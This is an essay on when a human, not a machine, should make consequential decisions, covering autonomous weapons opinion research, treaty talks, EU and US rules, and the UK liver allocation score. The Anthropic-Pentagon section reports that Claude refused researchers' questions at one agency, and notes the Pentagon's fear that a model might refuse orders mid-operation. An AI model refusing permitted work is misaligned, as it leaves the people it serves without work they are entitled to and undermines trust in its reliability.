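People also start out expecting the autonomous drone to make more mistakes. Another 300 Americans read the story without any risk figures and estimated the chance of misidentification themselves. Their estimates averaged about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Those who thought the autonomous drone was safer were more likely to choose it, but people who thought the risks were about equal still tended to prefer the piloted one.

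The researchers found less evidence that people were worried about responsibility. Some participants who read that the risks were equal also read that officers would be held accountable if the strike unlawfully killed civilians, but this did not make them significantly more willing to use the autonomous drone. In a separate survey of 1,037 people, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but they were no less likely than others to choose it. These results suggest that concern about accountability is not why most people prefer the pilot, although a single sentence about accountable officers may not have been very convincing.

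The results on dignity are mixed. A month after the experiment, 836 of the participants answered questions about whether even terrorists deserve dignity, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and whether an automated execution machine would violate prisoners' dignity. Those with stronger concerns were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but this link was much weaker when that drone was safer. The link is also partly due to the questions themselves, because someone who thinks only humans should kill humans has more or less stated a preference for the pilot. In the survey of 1,037 people, 41% thought it less ethical to be killed by a program, but 71% saw no difference in dignity, so some people evidently object to automated killing without seeing it as a matter of dignity.

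How researchers ask for reasons also affects the answers. *Algorithmic Aversion?* cites a 2020 Ipsos survey in which about 66% of those who opposed the weapons agreed that such weapons would cross a moral line. But when participants in the drone experiment explained their choice in their own words, mistakes were the concern mentioned by most of those who preferred the pilot and had read nothing about the risks. People can easily agree with a moral statement on a list, so the explanations they volunteer are probably a better guide to their reasons, even if they don't always know why they prefer something.

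Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues extended this research to Brazil, Germany and China as well as the United States in *Mind over Metal*. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about targeting risks had similar effects in all four countries, although Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. This matters because earlier experiments often used terrorists as targets, and people might have accepted the weapon only because they disliked those it would kill.

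Some people therefore seem to object to removing humans from life-or-death decisions, while others' opposition to autonomous weapons depends on what they expect the weapons to achieve. *Morally Opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026), which Jungherr and colleagues summarise, reaches a similar conclusion.

The two can coexist in the same person. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) asked 1,046 Americans about military strikes that differed in weapon type, expected civilian deaths and chance of success. Civilian deaths mattered most, but people often preferred a strike with a weapon they found acceptable to one that would kill fewer civilians with a weapon they disliked. They disliked nuclear, biological and chemical weapons most. The experiment did not include autonomous weapons, which may never acquire the reputation that chemical weapons have from their long and horrifying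 history.

This is a problem for campaigners who rely on public opinion. If autonomous weapons become better than human-operated ones at telling fighters from civilians, many people who now oppose them may change their minds. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka therefore think campaigners should combine the argument about accidents with the argument that automated killing is immoral in itself. That may be good advice on persuasion, but it doesn't show that automated killing is immoral in itself.

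### What human control could require

Many supporters of new rules want to require "meaningful human control", but nobody can apply the phrase until somebody defines it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed a definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). It has two conditions:

1. *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant human reasons for and against what it does, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
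2. *Tracing*: among the people who designed or use the system, there is at least one who understands what it can do and recognises that others may fairly hold them responsible for it.

By "system" they mean the people and their organisation as well as the machine. Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack, so a machine that nobody is watching could in principle meet both. An officer who approves a target after a 20-second glance may not provide meaningful control, because his approval barely depends on whether there are reasons to spare the target.

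The United States uses a different phrase. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, and the Congressional Research Service's 2026 primer still treats it as American policy. The directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons, but senior officials must approve most of them before development and again before soldiers receive them, and the weapons must pass realistic tests. A weapon must also keep its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask for human input.

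What counts as "appropriate" varies with the weapon and the situation. The Congressional Research Service explains that the phrase requires humans to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it manually. An officer can therefore meet the directive's requirement by exercising judgement only before launch.

### One drone and three situations

The difference is easiest to see with a loitering drone, which circles over an area until it finds a target. *Algorithmic Aversion?* describes Harpy, an Israeli drone of this kind that looks for enemy radar signals and dives into their source. Once it finds a signal that matches its program, the people who launched it can no longer stop it. Suppose an officer sends a similar drone to destroy an enemy's air defence radars.

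In one situation, she has trained with the drone and has reliable intelligence that the radars are in an empty desert. In another, everything is the same at launch, but the enemy then drives a radar into the courtyard of a hospital. In the last, the radars are in the desert again, but she received the drone yesterday and doesn't know what it might mistake for a military radar.

| Situation | Does it satisfy the American directive? | Tracking? | Tracing? |
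|---|---|---|---|
| Trained officer, empty desert | Yes | Yes, if civilians were very unlikely to be there | Yes |
| Trained officer, radar moves to a hospital | Probably, if she set sensible limits | No | Yes |
| Untrained officer, empty desert | No, because operators need training | Yes, on the same condition | Not to her, though perhaps to whoever issued the drone |

The hospital case shows how the two standards differ. A human pilot who saw the hospital would have a strong reason to turn back, but the drone detects only the radar signal, so that reason cannot affect what it does. The directive is mainly about whether people exercised good judgement in designing and launching the weapon, while tracking is about whether reasons can still influence the attack itself.

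An artillery shell also flies on if an ambulance arrives after the gun has fired, yet hardly anyone says that the gunner lacks control. The main difference between the shell and a circling drone is how long each stays in the air. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any hour that civilians will move close to the target. The chance of this happening is about 0.03% during a shell's one-minute flight, 2% if a drone circles for an hour, and about 11% if it circles for six. The officer could therefore reduce the danger a good deal by limiting the flight to one hour, without improving the drone. She could also limit the area it covers or keep a radio link to call it back before it dives.

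The directive's requirements on time and area can bring the two standards closer together, but only if the commander sets tight limits. If she intends the drone to search a whole province for six hours, it can do so and still meet those requirements.

Some definitions of meaningful human control are stricter than either standard. One, described by Jungherr and colleagues, requires that a person be able to monitor the system in real time and step in when something goes wrong. The drone fails that test in all three situations, even when a trained officer uses it to destroy a radar in an empty desert. Anyone who wants to apply this definition to all weapons would have to explain why that attack is worse than firing a missile at the same radar.

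Tracking has its own problem, because people disagree about which reasons are relevant. If a commander wants to hit the hospital, a drone that carries out his wish is responding to his reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer that the relevant reasons are moral ones, but then nobody can tell whether a weapon is under control without first settling a moral question. That makes tracking more useful to a designer than to a court. The American phrase is so flexible that an army can decide for itself whether it has complied. Treaty negotiators could avoid both problems by writing rules that an inspector can check, such as a maximum flight time, a list of permitted targets and a working method of recall.

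### The treaty talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although the laws of war apply to them. Since 2016, a group of government experts has discussed the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty restricts or bans weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

On 4 September 2026, the experts reached consensus on the elements of a possible new instrument but left open whether it should be legally binding. In October, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. The convention's review conference in Geneva, which ended early on 21 November, gave the experts two years to develop an instrument but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to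 the Turkish news channel A News. The experts are to work through 2027 and 2028 and recommend the instrument's legal form.

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the ICRC said governments had missed an opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, because governments have agreed to write a text after a decade of discussion, but it may only be voluntary guidance.

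The convention works by consensus, so a few countries can block what most others want. The United States and Russia reportedly opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, according to A News. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that spoke in favour of a treaty during the conference. That is well below 163, and some governments may find it easier to vote for a resolution than to argue for a treaty that a powerful ally opposes.

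Supporters of binding rules say that people can't reliably predict or limit what autonomous weapons do, which makes it hard to protect civilians. The UN human rights office doubts that machines can make the complex assessments the law requires and asks who would be accountable. It has also warned that armed groups and criminals could obtain weapons that target people unless states prohibit them. The ICRC wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target humans, with restrictions on the rest. Under the ICRC's proposal, an army could probably still use drones that target radars, within limits, but not drones that target soldiers.

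Governments that see no need for new obligations reply that existing law is adequate. It already forbids attacks that don't distinguish civilians from combatants or that cause disproportionate harm to civilians, and it applies to every weapon. In a 2018 paper for the same talks, the United States added that autonomous functions could protect civilians, for example by making weapons more accurate or making munitions self-destruct before a civilian can find them. Arkin makes a similar argument for robot soldiers.

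The reply is correct about indiscriminate attacks. A commander who sends an unreliable drone into a crowded town may break the law even without a new treaty. But existing law doesn't specify how long a drone may circle or how well its operator must understand it, so agreed limits could help even if civilian deaths were all that mattered. Existing law also won't satisfy people who think a machine wrongs the soldiers it kills, because an accurate weapon that attacks only soldiers can be lawful.

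The American point about accuracy is stronger against a ban on all autonomous weapons that target people. If one of these weapons eventually harmed fewer civilians than soldiers do, a permanent ban would lead to avoidable deaths. A ban would make more sense on the outcome view if states agreed to review it as evidence accumulated, though supporters of the dignity view would not want the ban to depend on that evidence.

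Supporters could also move the negotiations to another forum. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots suggested the General Assembly, where a majority could start talks without everyone's agreement. The ban on anti-personnel mines was negotiated outside the 1980 convention, and as Allison and colleagues note, the United States has not joined the ban. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could be stricter than anything the United States or Russia would accept in Geneva, but it would not bind them. It might still make the weapons harder to sell and embarrass governments that used them. Whether that is better than a weaker agreement that includes the major military powers depends on how weak the agreement would be, which nobody will know before 2028.

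### Anthropic and the Pentagon

While governments discussed limits for themselves, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, tried to set limits by contract. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that in July 2025 it was one of four companies that received Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Pentagon later wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic asked for two exceptions: fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

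Anthropic gave different reasons for the two exceptions. It said that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. It objected to fully autonomous weapons only because today's most advanced models are not reliable enough, so using them this way would endanger American soldiers and civilians. This objection is about errors, so it would lose its force if the models became reliable enough. It doesn't imply that a machine wrongs the people it kills.

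A promise to stay within the law would not have ruled out autonomous weapons, because American policy permits those that pass its reviews. But the Pentagon's request to use Claude in any lawful way does not show that it planned to put Claude in such a weapon.

After negotiations failed, President Trump told federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would designate the company a national security risk in the military supply chain, and he formally did so on 3 March under two laws. The designation allowed the government to stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products in military work, a much harsher step than declining to buy them.

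Anthropic challenged both designations in court and won one case. In August, a federal court in California found that the designation under one law was invalid and amounted to unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September by two votes to one.

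The majority accepted that the Pentagon had reasonable grounds for concern. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority held that the law did not require the company to have hostile intentions, but the dissenting judge disagreed. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after installation. The court still found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates.

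On 15 October, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Five days later, 17 former national security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations supported the request. They wrote that Hegseth had announced his decision before finding reasons for it, and that the ruling would discourage AI companies from setting safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). In mid-November, the ruling still stood while Anthropic's challenge continued.

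The cases concern what the government may do to a supplier that sets limits on how its product is used. No court has decided whether Claude is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon, or whether such weapons are acceptable. Both sides are arguing about control, but Anthropic wanted to keep an unreliable model from choosing targets without a person, while the Pentagon wanted to stop suppliers from interrupting military operations.

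The Pentagon's concern is reasonable. Voters can remove a government but not a company's managers, and an army can't plan around software that might refuse an order for reasons its officers don't know. But the Pentagon could address that concern by buying from another company. A company that knows how its model fails may be the first to see that a proposed use is dangerous, and it is less likely to tell the government if it expects to be punished for doing so.

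A supplier's refusal is a weak protection against autonomous weapons. By 1 May, the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems, so it could use another company's model without Anthropic's permission.

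## Rules requiring a human decision in medicine, driving and public administration

Governments have not agreed on a binding treaty about autonomous weapons, but some have passed laws about decisions made by machines in civilian life. A few of these laws require a person to make the decision. Others require only that a person can step in, or that a company is responsible for the outcome.

### What the laws ask of people

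Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include programs that sort emergency patients or screen job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, says developers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. If a program identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

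For most systems, nobody has to approve each decision. The article is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that remain after other safeguards, so it mainly reflects the precaution view. It will work only if overseers catch failures, and Green's warning that an oversight rule can make a flawed program seem safe also applies.

Companies don't have to comply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment postponed the rules for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment and law enforcement, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. An annotated copy of *Article 14* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

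Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, comes closer to a personal right to a human decision. For decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, it gives people a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*. An organisation may still automate one if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision. This reflects the accountability view, and perhaps the dignity view too, because the right doesn't depend on how accurate the program is.

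The word "solely" creates a loophole, since an employer could have someone sign whatever the program recommends. European regulators say human review must be meaningful, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score counts as an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. But Britain relaxed its version of the rules in 2025, while keeping tighter limits for sensitive information such as health records. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed clarifying that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it.

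California's 2024 law on health insurers is stricter. An insurer may use software to review a request for treatment, but only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse, delay or change treatment on grounds of medical necessity. The software must take account of the patient's own circumstances and can't rely only on data about groups. The patient therefore has somebody who can answer for a refusal, as the accountability view requires.

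The California law lets insurers use software alone to approve treatment. Requiring a doctor only for refusals also makes sense on the outcome view, because insurers save money by refusing and may be slow to notice a program that refuses too often. But the law sets no minimum time for the doctor's review. A doctor who signs a list of refusals in a minute would give patients about as little protection as civilians got from the officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each target.

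The rules on driverless cars mostly hold a company responsible instead of a driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than the average driver. It also makes a licensed operator responsible for journeys with no driver aboard. The government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. Germany's 2021 law allows cars to drive in approved areas with nobody aboard if a person elsewhere can switch them off and authorise unusual manoeuvres. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice to the company when its driverless car breaks a traffic law.

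These rules combine the outcome and accountability views, with some precaution in the German case. None of them requires a person to choose between braking and swerving, because someone watching from an office could not react in time.

### How a formula ranks liver patients

Surgeons have more time than drivers, and British liver transplants show how much a human can correct when a formula chooses the patient. Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that until 2018 each liver went to a transplant centre based on the donor's location, and doctors there offered it to a patient according to need. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, then introduced a national score to choose the patient. It applies to most adults waiting for a liver from a brain-dead donor, though patients in immediate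 danger come first.

When a liver becomes available in the UK, a program uses 28 facts about the donor and each patient to estimate how long that patient would live with the liver and how long without a transplant. The difference is the patient's Transplant Benefit Score, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues describe the score in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*

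However, the program counts only the next five years. Suppose two patients are waiting:

| Expected years of life | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Next five years, with the liver | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Next five years, without it | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| **Score** | **1.0** | **2.4** |
| Whole life, with the liver | 30 | 14 |
| Whole life, without it | 6 | 2.5 |
| **Lifetime gain** | **24** | **11.5** |

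The older patient gets the liver, although the younger one would gain about twice as many years from it. Narayanan and colleagues point out that most groups of patients can expect to live for about 4.5 of the five years after a transplant. The score therefore depends almost entirely on how soon someone would die without a transplant, even though its designers also wanted it to measure benefit.

The surgeon still decides whether to accept the liver. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the hospital has 45 minutes to respond and may accept a named offer only for the patient named. A surgeon who thinks another of her patients needs the liver more can decline the offer, but she can't give the liver to that patient instead. Hospitals seem to decline offers often. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month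 Review* reports that 69 patients received 11 or more offers each, and one received 34.

When a donor's heart has stopped, the local centre gets the liver first and can choose any patient on its list. These livers accounted for about a quarter of the transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years, so Britain uses both a formula and local judgement.

### What the surgeons could not see

For most of the scheme's first three years, the score rarely allocated a liver to anyone with cancer. The program predicted that a patient with cancer would live *longer* without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that this happened because the developers had used separate data for the two groups, and the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the formula in October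 2022. Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, used the episode to argue for transparency.

A surgeon had approved every transplant during those years, but surgeons could accept or decline only the offers their patients received, and the flaw meant that cancer patients seldom received one. A doctor who noticed one patient waiting a long time might not have suspected the formula, because livers are scarce and many patients wait. To find the flaw, somebody had to compare results across many patients or run the formula on a simulated waiting list.

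Younger patients have been at a disadvantage for longer. A patient group warned in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that a five-year limit would underestimate how much young people gain from a transplant. The developers used five years because they did not have longer follow-up data readily available. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* later found that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than those over 60. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) quotes a finding that the score could rank older patients who were not ill enough to qualify for the waiting list above many younger patients with severe disease.

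NHS Blood and Transplant told the BBC that the system was saving lives, and Narayanan and colleagues accept that it has saved more lives than the old one. The longer record is less clear. Before the change, 10–11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. In the years since, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, though the pandemic may explain some of the worse years. A formula can also save lives overall while treating one group unfairly.

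### Who should choose the rule

The cancer flaw was simply a mistake, because nobody thinks cancer makes people live longer. The age dispute is partly about a mistake and partly about values. If the aim is to gain as many years of life as possible, a five-year limit is the wrong measure. But someone could defend the result by arguing that the 60-year-old is closer to death and that a hospital should save the person in most danger. Others would favour the person who has had fewer years of life, or would give lower priority to people whose drinking damaged their liver. As with kidney exchange, measuring accuracy cannot settle which of these priorities is right.

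Choosing the rule is a separate decision from applying it. The choice settles whose claims count for more, and the public should have a say in it because anyone might need a liver. Applying the rule means estimating survival for hundreds of patients within minutes, which a program can do better than a person. A surgeon considering one offer is badly placed to choose the rule, because she can't see the patients in other hospitals and nobody has authorised her to decide for the country how a year of life at 30 compares with one at 60.

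Changing the rule can also help patients whom a sympathetic surgeon can't. Royal Free London's *Survival against odds* describes critically ill liver patients, 70% of whom died within 28 days. Many died or became too ill for surgery before a suitable donor was found. NHS Blood and Transplant changed the national rules to give such patients priority.

Narayanan and colleagues would accept a rule that maximises years of life only if it came from a democratic process. They don't think being easy to calculate justifies such a rule. Democratic processes can be slow, however. They mention that public participation in designing an American formula for allocating kidneys took a decade, while a far worse system stayed in use. The public can also choose badly. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint in Michigan stopped using a computer program to find defective water pipes and went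 back to having people decide where to look, and it found far fewer.

Consultation alone isn't enough either, because the patients who warned about the five-year limit did so through official channels. The developers should have had to publish an answer, along with test results broken down by age and disease, before the scheme began. NHS Blood and Transplant has since reviewed the scheme. In its *Response to the NLOS Review*, PSC Support strongly agrees that the scheme needs to change. Ian Rowe, a co-author of the 2023 article about the score's implausible results, is one of the two people who will lead the changes, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin*.

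### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Someone denied a benefit or parole may feel entitled to have a person decide, even if the rule is fair. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) asks what could justify such a right when a government uses a program to decide. People already shape every program by choosing its data and goal, so he concludes that the right must mean, more narrowly, that a human makes or reviews the decision *after* the program has assessed the case.

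He argues that accuracy doesn't justify requiring a human decision, because programs usually make fewer mistakes than people at the predictions that suit them. He also doubts that a human decision is more dignified. An official who spends a few minutes judging a welfare claimant may humiliate her, and she might prefer a program that can't look down on her. He doesn't accept that the state owes everyone a decision based on individual evidence either, since human officials don't always have such evidence.

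Catherine Taylor's case is harder for Huq to answer. Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost federal housing help because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. A conscientious employee looked into the result and found the error. Huq objects to the obvious remedy, letting everyone appeal to a human, because people with weak claims would appeal too, wealthier and better-informed people might appeal most, and officials can't easily tell who is right.

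Suppose a program wrongly refuses housing to 20 applicants and rightly refuses it to 200. Ten of the 20 appeal, and officials correct 8 of those mistakes. Sixty of the 200 also appeal, and officials wrongly approve 15, so the appeals add 7 errors overall. They might still be worthwhile if refusing a home to someone who qualifies is at least twice as bad as giving one to someone who doesn't. But if homes are so scarce that each wrong approval takes one from a person who qualifies, the appeals do more harm than good.

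Huq cites some evidence that human discretion can make decisions worse. In some studies, probation officers who overrode a risk score made the predictions less accurate. In 2005, the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a simple algorithm. Differences between judges then almost doubled in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew.

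He therefore suggests a right to a *well-calibrated machine decision*. The program would at least have to avoid flawed training data and meet its industry's usual performance standards. Huq leaves the requirements of privacy, equality and due process for later work. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* explains that such a right does not entitle anyone to a correct decision, and that reviewers should look at the program's overall performance as well as individual cases. The liver score supports his view, because that kind of review could find a flaw that surgeons had missed for years.

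Huq's proposal excludes decisions with an ethical component, for which he thinks machines are unsuitable. This rules out much of what courts do. He would also not use machines where there is too little data or no good measure of what the program is supposed to predict.

### What a hearing adds

Catherine Taylor might not be satisfied to learn that the program was well calibrated, because she still wouldn't know why it refused her. A low error rate would at least lower Jason's own risk, but when an accurate, high risk score keeps a prisoner in prison, the benefit goes entirely to other people. If a government takes away someone's liberty for the sake of others, it owes that person its reasons and a chance to show that they don't apply.

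*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes judging whether a rule respects this claim by how far it takes account of the individual, how uncertain its prediction is and how much harm it could do. By this test, hardly anyone is owed an explanation for a film recommendation, but a program that affects parole has to meet a high standard.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that decisions about people involve moral considerations that algorithms can't yet handle and may never be able to, and that relying on numbers changes the decision itself. For example, a parole board can consider whether a man has changed, but a program may only estimate how often people with similar records reoffend. They also say that humans often perform badly when they review a program's output, so their argument supports keeping some decisions away from programs more than it supports adding a human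 reviewer. Wisconsin's Supreme Court took a middle course in 2016, allowing judges to consider a risk score but not as the deciding factor in whether an offender could safely live in the community.

People can have a right to know the reasons for a decision without a right to have a human make it. Narayanan and colleagues recount the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old liver patient, which the Financial Times reported. She learned by accident that the score existed, and when she asked the health service about it, she was repeatedly told she wouldn't understand. She then found a web app, built by a surgeon and his team, that calculates the score, and realised how it treated younger patients. She could hardly have tested a surgeon's private judgement this way, but her doctors couldn't override the score and she had no way to appeal.

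A hearing could meet much of this need without letting an official overrule the program on a hunch. The official could correct false information and run the program again, which is all Catherine Taylor needed. Requiring evidence for each correction would limit the new errors that worry Huq. If the complaint is about the rule itself, as Meredith's was, the official could send it to the people who can change the rule, and they would have to reply. Huq accepts that individual reviews may help reveal wider problems. Several complaints from young patients would justify checking how the score treats age.

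This would not be enough for decisions that depend on mercy, remorse or how much risk the public should accept from a particular person. Those decisions require somebody to make a moral judgement, even when there is no false entry to correct.

### How these decisions compare with killing in war

Whether a human should decide depends partly on who benefits, whether people consent, whether anyone can measure errors or reverse them, and how much time there is.

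| Decision | Does the person affected benefit? | Do they consent? | Can we measure errors? | Can we reverse them? | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating on a patient | Yes, if it goes well | Usually | Mostly | Often not | Minutes to weeks |
| Offering a liver | Only whoever gets it | To joining the list, not to the formula | Survival, but not fairness | Not after the transplant | 45 minutes per offer |
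| Refusing to pay for treatment | Rarely | Not to the refusal | Partly, through appeals | Yes, if the appeal is quick enough | Usually days |
| Driving with no human aboard | Yes, if it is safer | Passengers only | Yes | Not deaths or serious injuries | A second or less |
| Refusing parole | Rarely | No | Partly | Yes, except for the lost time | Usually weeks |
| Attacking a person | No | No | Seldom | No | Seconds to days |

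It is hard to justify giving someone a human decision if she would benefit from a machine's more accurate one. The question is easier to settle when she can consent, as when a hospital lets a patient choose a doctor and accept the extra risk. A pedestrian cannot choose whether the car approaching her is driverless, but she benefits if it is less likely than a human driver to hit her. The target of an attack neither benefits nor consents, although civilians nearby may be safer if the weapon is accurate.

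Good measurements can show that a machine does better, or that its human reviewer improves the results. Without them, handing the decision to a machine is harder to justify. Parole decisions are hard to assess because nobody finds out whether a prisoner who was refused parole would have reoffended, so wrongful refusals are much harder to detect than wrongful releases. Armies have a similar problem if they never learn whom an attack killed.

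People often say that irreversible decisions need a human. That is a good argument if the human prevents more errors than she adds, or can delay the action while someone checks. Otherwise, irreversible harm is just as good a reason to want the more accurate machine, as in Jason's case. When people can reverse an error, a program can decide first and a human can hear appeals. This works for many insurance and welfare decisions, but someone killed by a weapon can't appeal, so any useful review must come before the attack.

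More time strengthens the case for having a human decide if she can use it to gather information. A parole board has weeks to question a prisoner. In decisions about using weapons, the time available varies more. A ship's crew may have only seconds, but an army that has watched a suspect for three days usually has time for someone to examine the evidence.

The case for requiring a human decision is therefore strongest for an attack on a person that isn't urgent. Automation makes each drone strike cheaper, so armies may carry out more of them. Even Huq, who rejects a general right to a human decision, thinks there might be an obligation to keep a person involved if that reduced the number of strikes without seriously harming the war effort.

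Refusing someone parole or payment for treatment resembles an attack in one important way, because the person harmed is not the one who benefits. But the person refused may still be alive to challenge the decision, so a program's mistake need not be final if someone has the authority to correct it in time.
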